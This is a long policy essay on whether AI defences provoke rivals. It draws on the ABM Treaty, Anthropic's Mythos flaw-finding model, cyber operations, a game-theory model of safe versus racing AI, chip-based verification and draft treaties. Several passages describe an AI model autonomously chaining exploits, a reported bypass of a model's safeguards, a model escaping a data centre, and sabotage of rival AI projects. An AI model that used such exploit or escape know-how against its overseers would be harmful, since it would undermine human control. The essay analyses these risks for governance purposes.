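Few weapons are as purely defensive as a fort. Anti-aircraft missiles only threaten planes that come near them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even purely defensive measures don't prove peaceful intentions, since Hitler also built a line of forts. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) adds that when defence has the advantage, every state adopts it, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. A country that verifies all its software therefore reveals little to its rivals about its plans.

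### Why the superpowers limited missile shields

If two enemies can each destroy the other's cities even after suffering a surprise attack, neither has much reason to attack first. A shield over one side's cities upsets this balance, even though it can't hurt anyone.

A missile shield can help an aggressor far more than a victim. Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of the victim's. The victim could still fire 50, enough to deter almost anybody. Now one state builds a shield that can stop 45 missiles. If the other state fires all 1,000, the shield barely helps, because 955 get through. But if the shield's owner strikes first, only 5 of the other state's remaining 50 get through.

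The rival's obvious response is to build more missiles. To get 50 past a shield that stops 45, it needs 95 to survive a surprise attack. That requires 1,900 missiles in all, 900 more than it would need without the shield.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty). They agreed in its preamble that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. The treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory but let each protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one site.

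Protecting silos raises no such alarm. If interceptors save 45 missiles from a surprise attack, the victim can fire back 95 instead of 50, but its cities are as exposed as before. Jervis counts hardened silos and warning systems as purely defensive because they don't make a first strike easier.

The treaty lasted thirty years. According to NTI's history of it, President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw because he wanted a defence against limited attacks. China had warned that such a shield would harm others without benefiting the United States. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia abandoned START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons, partly in response. But Vladimir Putin also said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia and that Russia could overcome any new shield. A weak shield causes less alarm than a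 strong one, and Russia still had enough missiles not to be very worried.

### One tool for patching and for breaking in

A proof about one's own software helps protect that software, but a search for flaws can also threaten rivals. Countries run much of the same software, so an AI that finds a hole in an American server's copy of Linux has also found it in many Chinese servers. Whether this counts as defence depends on what the finder does with the flaw. Other governments would struggle to tell a government that reports every flaw from one that reports nine out of ten and keeps the tenth for its spies.

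Defenders also have honest reasons to learn how to attack. Jervis notes that a state that wants to know whether its missile submarines are safe has to study ways of hunting submarines, and its rival then has to worry about the safety of its own submarines. Similarly, ARIA pays a team to attack the components its other teams build.

Project Glasswing has tested how rivals react to a programme of this kind. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), reports that a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that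 gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of the flaws, and wrote many of the attacks, without human guidance.

Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, so it did not release the model publicly. It gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

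In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. They were based in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A few unnamed Indian organisations also received the model, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

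Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 such flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain them, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

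At that point, Anthropic knew of up to 1,282 serious unpatched holes in open-source software used all over the world. It intended to have them all repaired, but any spy agency would have liked to read the list. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic had published a short code computed from the details. The code did not reveal the flaw, but it would let Anthropic prove later that it had known about it. The code could not show that nobody had used the flaw while it stayed open. A foreign government had to trust Anthropic, and also trust that the American government would not get the list.

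### How governments reacted

American officials wanted Anthropic's Mythos model but also feared it. In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing its use in federal agencies while efforts to blacklist Anthropic as a risk to the government's supply chain continued. In a government test, the model found flaws in classified American systems (Constantin, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026).

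On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public version with guardrails against use in cyberattacks. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for every customer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials believed they had found a way round Fable's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. If that is right, the government treated an ordinary defensive request as evidence of danger.

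Others described the episode differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the weakness. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had got into Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

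Dozens of security experts protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders (TechCrunch, *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*, 2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary let trusted defenders use Mythos 5 again but kept the restriction on Fable 5 (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. Since October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

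Chinese officials had no access to Mythos. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that by August they privately feared it could become an offensive cyber weapon. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, but gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

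Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. When Anthropic announced its defensive project, it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. By mid-September Anthropic's chief executive was urging Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, and the Chinese foreign ministry objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). None of this shows that anyone planned an attack, but a minister responsible for Chinese networks would have been careless to assume that nobody would ever use the model to attack them.

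American officials may soon have the same worry about a Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, who predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year.

### How defence turns into prevention

Defenders also tend to expand what they defend. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he learned of a new region Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. American cyber policy has moved outwards in a similar way.

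Hardening starts with owners patching their own systems, which needs nobody else's consent. They can also expel intruders from their own networks. Hardening gets more difficult when intruders are in a network whose owner does nothing about them. In 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to leave hidden ways back into thousands of servers. A federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of these servers in the United States and delete the hackers' code. The FBI did not ask the owners beforehand, though it tried to tell them afterwards. It left the original flaws unpatched.

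This operation resembles the case of the outsider who repairs a negligent water utility's network, except that a judge approved it. A court's authority replaces the owner's consent, so the operation is as hard to classify as a national law that halts a training run.

Even that substitute for consent is missing across borders. In 2023 the FBI and several European police forces took control of Qakbot, a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers. They redirected its traffic to FBI servers, which sent the infected computers a program that removed the malware. Only about 200,000 of the computers were in the United States, and an American warrant has no authority over the owner of a computer in a country that took no part. Most of those owners would probably have agreed if anyone had asked, since the operation removed the malware and did them no apparent harm.

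The next step beyond hardening is to attack the attackers. In 2018 the US Department of Defense adopted a doctrine called "defend forward", under which it disrupts hostile cyber activity at its source, even when that activity falls short of armed conflict. American newspapers later reported that on the day of that year's midterm elections, the military's Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. Neither the company nor the Russian government had agreed. Cyber Command also runs "hunt forward" missions, in which it searches another country's networks for intruders at that country's invitation. The two activities may use the same skills, but only hunt forward missions have the consent of the country whose networks are involved.

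Defending forward can leave a bystander without the use of a computer, because attackers often work through machines they have hijacked. Supporters argue that someone who breaks into other people's computers can hardly complain when the victims break into theirs. This is persuasive only if the target is the attacker's own server.

Finally, a defender can try to stop others from making the tools of attack. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before Iran had a weapon to use. The AI equivalent is sabotaging rival data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent. A government can also take the milder step of denying others the tools, as the US government did in June.

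The reasoning behind this last step is old. Metternich, the Austrian chancellor who dominated European diplomacy after Napoleon, accepted that no state should interfere in another's internal affairs. But he argued that a mistake inside one state could disturb its neighbours, and so was itself a kind of interference. He concluded that great powers had a duty to supervise smaller ones, in the name of everyone's independence. Anyone who wants to close a foreign laboratory before its AI has harmed anybody has to make much the same argument.

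Project Glasswing shows one way a defensive programme could create pressure to slow rivals. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so its partners had that long to patch. Delaying those companies would give the defenders more time, which is a reason to want them slowed even for someone who cares only about defence.

Successful hardening should reduce this pressure. Jervis compares Britain, which had the sea to protect it and could wait until an aggressor's plans were obvious, with Austria, which had strong neighbours on every side and felt that it had to intervene early. A country whose hospitals and power stations keep working under attack can likewise leave most attackers alone. The United States began to defend forward after years of break-ins to poorly protected networks, which fits this explanation, though governments act abroad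 for many reasons. So unfinished defences seem more likely than finished ones to lead to prevention.

### Giving the defences away

Supporters of hardening can reply that a proof or a patch, unlike a navy, is purely protective, and that they can share it with everyone. A repaired Linux kernel protects servers in Shanghai as well as Chicago. ARIA's tools are already open source by default.

A free patch protects owners who install it quickly, but it can also help attackers break into other machines. Attackers compare the old version of the program with the new one, work out what the patch repaired, and then target machines that haven't been updated, including old equipment that nobody can update. A proof reveals less, since it describes a program that no longer has the flaw. But people searching for proofs also find flaws in existing programs, as Claude did when it found hundreds of bugs in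 open-source libraries, and whoever runs the tools first learns about those flaws first.

Rivals may also doubt that promised defences will ever be shared. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share dairy equipment. In 2001 Russia proposed a common system, with mobile units and multinational crews protecting all of Europe, but the two sides never built it. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from transferring their anti-missile systems to other states, because sharing them with allies would have extended the defences.

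Verified software avoids part of this problem. Gorbachev would have had to trust American engineers about how an American interceptor worked, but a Chinese utility that downloads a verified firewall can read the specification and check the proof without trusting the people who wrote them. Copying the firewall costs the giver nothing, and nobody can take the utility's copy back.

Sharing would also deal with an objection from the missile case. If one state made its power grid immune to cyberattack and could still hack others, it could attack their grids without fearing a reply in kind. That advantage disappears once every grid has the same protection. The danger is greatest while one side is ahead, so the timing of sharing matters. The comparison with missiles is imperfect, because a state with a verified grid still has to fear ordinary weapons, and no government is close to having a grid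 that nobody can hack.

However, Beijing most fears the flaw-finding model, which Anthropic can't safely give away. With Mythos, China could protect software that only it uses, but it could also search Western software for holes. Anthropic could instead offer to search Chinese programs for China, but then China would have to show an American company the code that runs its infrastructure. In Montgomery's terms, sharing patches is a small concession that reveals little about motives, while sharing the model would be a large one that endangers the giver.

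### A dangerous project behind a verified firewall

Giving defences away makes one problem worse, because AI developers can use them too. An open-source firewall with a valid proof protects a reckless laboratory and a hospital equally well.

Hardening a data centre keeps thieves from copying a dangerous model, and ARIA's proposed permissions for AI agents would make it harder for the model to escape on its own. The same barriers also keep out anyone who wants to see what the laboratory is training, or to interrupt it.

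In the earlier example of deterrence by sabotage, a government valued winning the race at 100, having its project wrecked at −20 and holding back at 0. If a rival's hackers have a 90 per cent chance of wrecking the project, racing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, and the government holds back. If a verified firewall cuts that chance to 50 per cent, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, so the government no longer has a reason to hold back, even though the firewall has damaged nobody's property.

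By blocking the mildest way to interrupt a project, hardening software could also lead a frightened rival to use violence, since a proof about the network gives no protection against a missile. People who oppose all sabotage may still welcome stronger data centres, because they make a covert attack less tempting. Their view makes most sense if the project inside is safe, which outsiders can't confirm without a way to inspect it.

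The ABM Treaty suggests how to separate protection from concealment. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which in practice meant mostly satellites, and not to deliberately hide its systems from them. A hardened silo could still be visible to satellites. A frontier data centre's firewall could similarly be specified to block every command from outside but always let an inspector's instruments send out a few agreed measurements, such as how much computing the centre uses for training. A proof could show that the firewall lets these measurements out unaltered and lets nothing else out.

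The owner would have to agree to install such a firewall and let inspectors check that no second network bypassed it. An inspector who discovered a forbidden training run still could not stop it from outside, and would need the owner or the owner's government to act.

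## Could agreement take the place of force?

Governments hesitate to hold back their own developers while rivals carry on. Dalrymple modelled this problem as a game in an appendix to his 2024 thesis for ARIA. In the game, two players can both settle on safe AI without being forced, as long as each is confident enough that the other will.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Each player chooses between safe AI and mainstream AI. Choosing safe AI means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. Dalrymple scores an accident as 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned as 1. He then assumes the following:

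- Mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident, and safe AI a 0.6 per cent chance.
- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win the race. A safe player beats a mainstream one only 5 per cent of the time.
- A player who loses to aligned mainstream AI gets 10 per cent of what the winner gets. A player who loses to safe AI gets 99 per cent, because Dalrymple expects a safe winner to share.
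- The transition lasts ten years. During it, safe AI earns 16.9 per cent of what mainstream AI would earn, and afterwards it earns just as much.

Dalrymple discounts future income by 5.33 per cent a year, the American central bank's interest rate at the time. At that rate, the first ten years account for 40.5 per cent of all future value and the later years for 59.5 per cent. Safe AI is therefore worth 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66, if no accident happens. The four payoffs follow from these figures:

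- If both players choose safe AI, each gets 0.994 × 0.66, which is still about 0.66.
- If both choose mainstream AI, they avoid an accident half the time, and then each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1. That gives 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28.
- A mainstream player facing a safe one gets 0.95 × 0.5 for winning without an accident, plus 0.05 × 0.65 for losing to safe AI, or about 0.51.
- A safe player facing a mainstream one gets 0.05 × 0.66 for winning, plus 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 for losing to AI that turns out to be aligned, or about 0.08.

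| A player's own choice | Payoff if the other chooses safe AI | Payoff if the other chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe AI, neither gains by switching alone, because the switcher's payoff would fall from 0.66 to 0.51. The same is true if both choose mainstream AI, where switching alone would lower the payoff from 0.28 to 0.08. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* calls such a situation a Nash equilibrium, which is the standard term. This game has two of them, and both players prefer the safe one.

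Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag goes hungry if the other chases a rabbit. As *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, the hunters will cooperate if each is assured that the other will. Assurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does.

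The payoffs show how much assurance a player needs. If the other player chooses safe AI with probability *p*, safe AI is the better choice when

0.66*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) > 0.51*p* + 0.28(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 0.15*p* > 0.20(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 57 per cent. Verified AI helps by earning money during the transition. If it earned nothing for those ten years, so that choosing safe AI amounted to a pause, the same formulas give a threshold of about 70 per cent.

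The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent accident risk. Dalrymple chose that figure because it is the least confident guess about an event with two possible outcomes, not because of evidence about AI. If the risk is below about 34 per cent, his formulas produce a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice even against someone who is certain to be safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. A player who held that view and discounted the future at 5.33 per cent would race, but a more patient one might not. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, which Dalrymple also considers, the safe outcome becomes stable once the accident risk passes about 9 per cent.

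### Penalties, and players who stay out

Penalties make cooperation easier. Suppose the players agree that anyone who builds mainstream AI will lose 0.1, perhaps through trade restrictions. Building mainstream AI then yields 0.41 against a safe player and 0.18 against a mainstream one, and the threshold falls from 57 per cent to 29. A penalty above 0.2 makes safe AI the better choice whatever the other player does, so the dangerous equilibrium disappears. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and by then the penalised player may no longer want the agreement.

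More players make cooperation harder. If ten developers are racing and one defector is enough to spoil the outcome for the rest, each has to be 57 per cent sure that all nine others will choose safe AI. If the nine decide independently, that means being about 94 per cent sure of each.

Dalrymple's game also leaves out the holdout, a third player who joins nothing and builds mainstream AI whatever the others do. A rough extension of the game shows how much this matters. Suppose two signatories choose safe AI and beat the holdout with probability *w*. Each gets about 0.66 if they win and 0.05 if they lose. A signatory that breaks the agreement gets about 0.51, as before. Keeping to the agreement is then the better choice only if

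0.66*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) > 0.51

which requires *w* to be above about 75 per cent. In the original game, a safe player beats an equally advanced mainstream rival only 5 per cent of the time. One strong holdout would therefore break up the agreement, because the signatories would do better to race as well.

On these figures, an agreement can last without everyone joining if the holdouts are so far behind that safe AI will usually beat them. When a holdout is closer than that, the signatories can pay it to join, deny it what it needs, or damage its projects.

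### Chips that report on themselves

To be 57 per cent sure of a rival, a government first needs a way to check what the rival is doing. In a three-part report for ARIA, Aarne and Petrie studied one option, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They would add a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor could produce checkable statements about what the chip has done and what it will do. For example, it might certify that a chip was used throughout March to answer customers' questions and trained nothing, without revealing the questions.

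*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the report, describes two kinds of agreement that the chips could support. Under verification-based agreements, the chips provide reports and governments respond to violations. Under ruleset-based agreements, the chips enforce the rules directly by blocking forbidden work.

Either kind requires rival governments to trust the same device. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, and a government might fear the same of a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to build trust:

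- Experts from several countries review an existing design, ideally an open-source one. They mention seL4, the kernel that protected the HACMS helicopter, as a possible component.
- Rival countries design a new device together and justify every choice to one another.
- Each bloc builds its own guarantee processor, and every chip carries both. The chip locks if their outputs disagree, so a back door in one is useless without a matching one in the other.

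Formal proofs would help with some of this. Aarne and Petrie expect the processor's software and logical design to be fairly easy to verify after the fact, but they expect physical defences against tampering to be much harder to verify.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 compromised chips, the chance would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works best against a government that wants to train a large model in secret, which takes thousands of chips. It works badly against a thief, who may need only one compromised device to smuggle out a powerful model.

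Holdouts could avoid the system by using ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies look for unregistered ones, much as they look for secret nuclear programmes. They accept that criminals could probably still get small amounts of unmonitored computing power, but expect the system to govern the most powerful models. They assume that states can retaliate to deter any cheating they detect.

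A country that refused to join might also be unable to buy chips that lack the guarantee processor. It would then have to accept the rules, build its own chip industry or do without the chips, the same choice it would face under export controls.

Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc design the guarantee processor for another's chips, because the designers could deliberately build flaws into the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict those chips. They consider requiring several approvers or a supermajority to consent to rule changes, and keeping a basic set of rules as a fallback and "bill of rights". Tegmark and Omohundro's tokens and Buterin's weekly signatures need similar protection.

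### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving today's AI in use. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues expect neither government to trust the other, so the treaty would protect each country's own intelligence gathering as well as joint inspections.

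The main limits apply to the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition approves and monitors it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit on training is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

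Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Ten such hidden clusters, if their owners could link them efficiently, would reach the upper limit in about ten weeks. The coalition would therefore also look for unusual electricity use, trace chips through the supply chain, make surprise inspections and rely on whistleblowers.

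Better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, so the treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons. The research ban is probably the treaty's most intrusive part, because a scientist could break it with a laptop.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both periods are far shorter than the ten years in Dalrymple's game. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant governments could face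 economic sanctions. They believe a coalition that was worried enough could bring in the remaining developers or "sufficiently suppress other AI development" to remove the threat.

Sanctions may fail against a government that thinks its survival depends on AI. Stopping its AI projects would then require sabotage or an attack, as in the strategies of deterrence, except that most of the world's governments might approve. A holdout with few chips and no nuclear weapons would be much easier to stop this way than China or the United States, and the risk of a general war would be lower.

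They acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's lead, forgo useful AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist, and include a plan for reaching it in stages.

### What the companies offered in November

American companies have begun to propose milder limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, rules on pace agreed between democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls.

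*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require companies to assess each new frontier model's risks, let government agencies or licensed organisations test it, and admit the evaluators. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could block a release, or training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

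Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day version of the waiting period and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not a response to an incident. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

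In Dalrymple's terms, Anthropic has made a small move towards safe AI without assurance that its rivals will follow. The move also gains little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and it would be only slightly worse. Amodei hopes pacing can gain a year or two.

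In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably needs an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research now, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume slowly while trying to slow China down, so even this plan for agreement keeps coercion, or at least withholding, as a fallback.

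OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Inspectors can count chips and operations, but a limit on ability needs a test that rivals can't secretly train their models to game.

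### Bills in Washington and talks with China

Voluntary limits last only as long as companies want them to. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards.

Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

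- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
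- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

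The strength of a power to block AI models depends on who has to prove what. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models through a well-defined administrative process, without arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. A law could require a checked proof instead of an official's judgement, which might work for a grid controller, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for a general-purpose frontier model.

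Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. After a summit in September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

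Neither government has accepted limits on training or inspectors in its data centres, so each still has little basis for being 57 per cent sure of the other. A hotline could still help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Washington is also trying to keep advanced chips from China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills aimed at restraining China that Amodei supports. Such controls may keep a potential holdout behind, but they also give Beijing reason to doubt that Washington wants a deal. In May, Ammann judged that timely consensus had become less likely, which still seems right about a treaty, although American politics has since moved towards regulation.

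### Whom an agreement still forces

Every arrangement that could hold for long binds some people who did not agree to it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who may be bound without agreeing | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Nobody | Nothing |
| An American law like the MONITOR Act | Congress and the president | American developers who object | The state blocks the model, if necessary through courts and police |
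| Chips with guarantee processors | Whoever sets the rules for the chips | Buyers who can find no other chips | The chip will not run |
| The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then other members | Developers and scientists in member countries, and countries that stay out | Prosecution at home, sanctions or suppression abroad |

A treaty between governments reaches companies only through national law. If the United States and China signed such a treaty, their officials would inspect data centres and prosecute researchers who carried on with forbidden work. Some of those researchers would think the treaty a terrible mistake. The American government showed in its June order to Anthropic that it can override a developer.

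A law still differs from sabotage by a rival. People can read it before they act, challenge it in court and elect legislators to repeal it, and it applies to the government's friends as well as its enemies. These protections are weaker in China, where courts answer to the Communist Party. A foreign holdout has almost none of them and no vote in the coalition.

An agreement also leaves fewer people to stop by force. A lab that carried out a pivotal act alone would have to stop every other developer and withstand their governments. A treaty between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, and each government would restrain its own companies through legal powers they already obey. The two governments would then have to deal only with developers elsewhere, most of whom depend on chips that the two countries or their allies control.

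The treaty's two strongest members are the hardest to punish. Nobody could stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty. If either power left a halt on AI, the other would probably follow, since a safe player facing a mainstream one has a payoff of 0.08 and could get 0.28 by racing. Agreement between these two countries has to rest on inspection and self-interest, because using force could start a nuclear war. Sanctions and sabotage are realistic mainly against weaker countries, which would also have had the least say in writing the rules.
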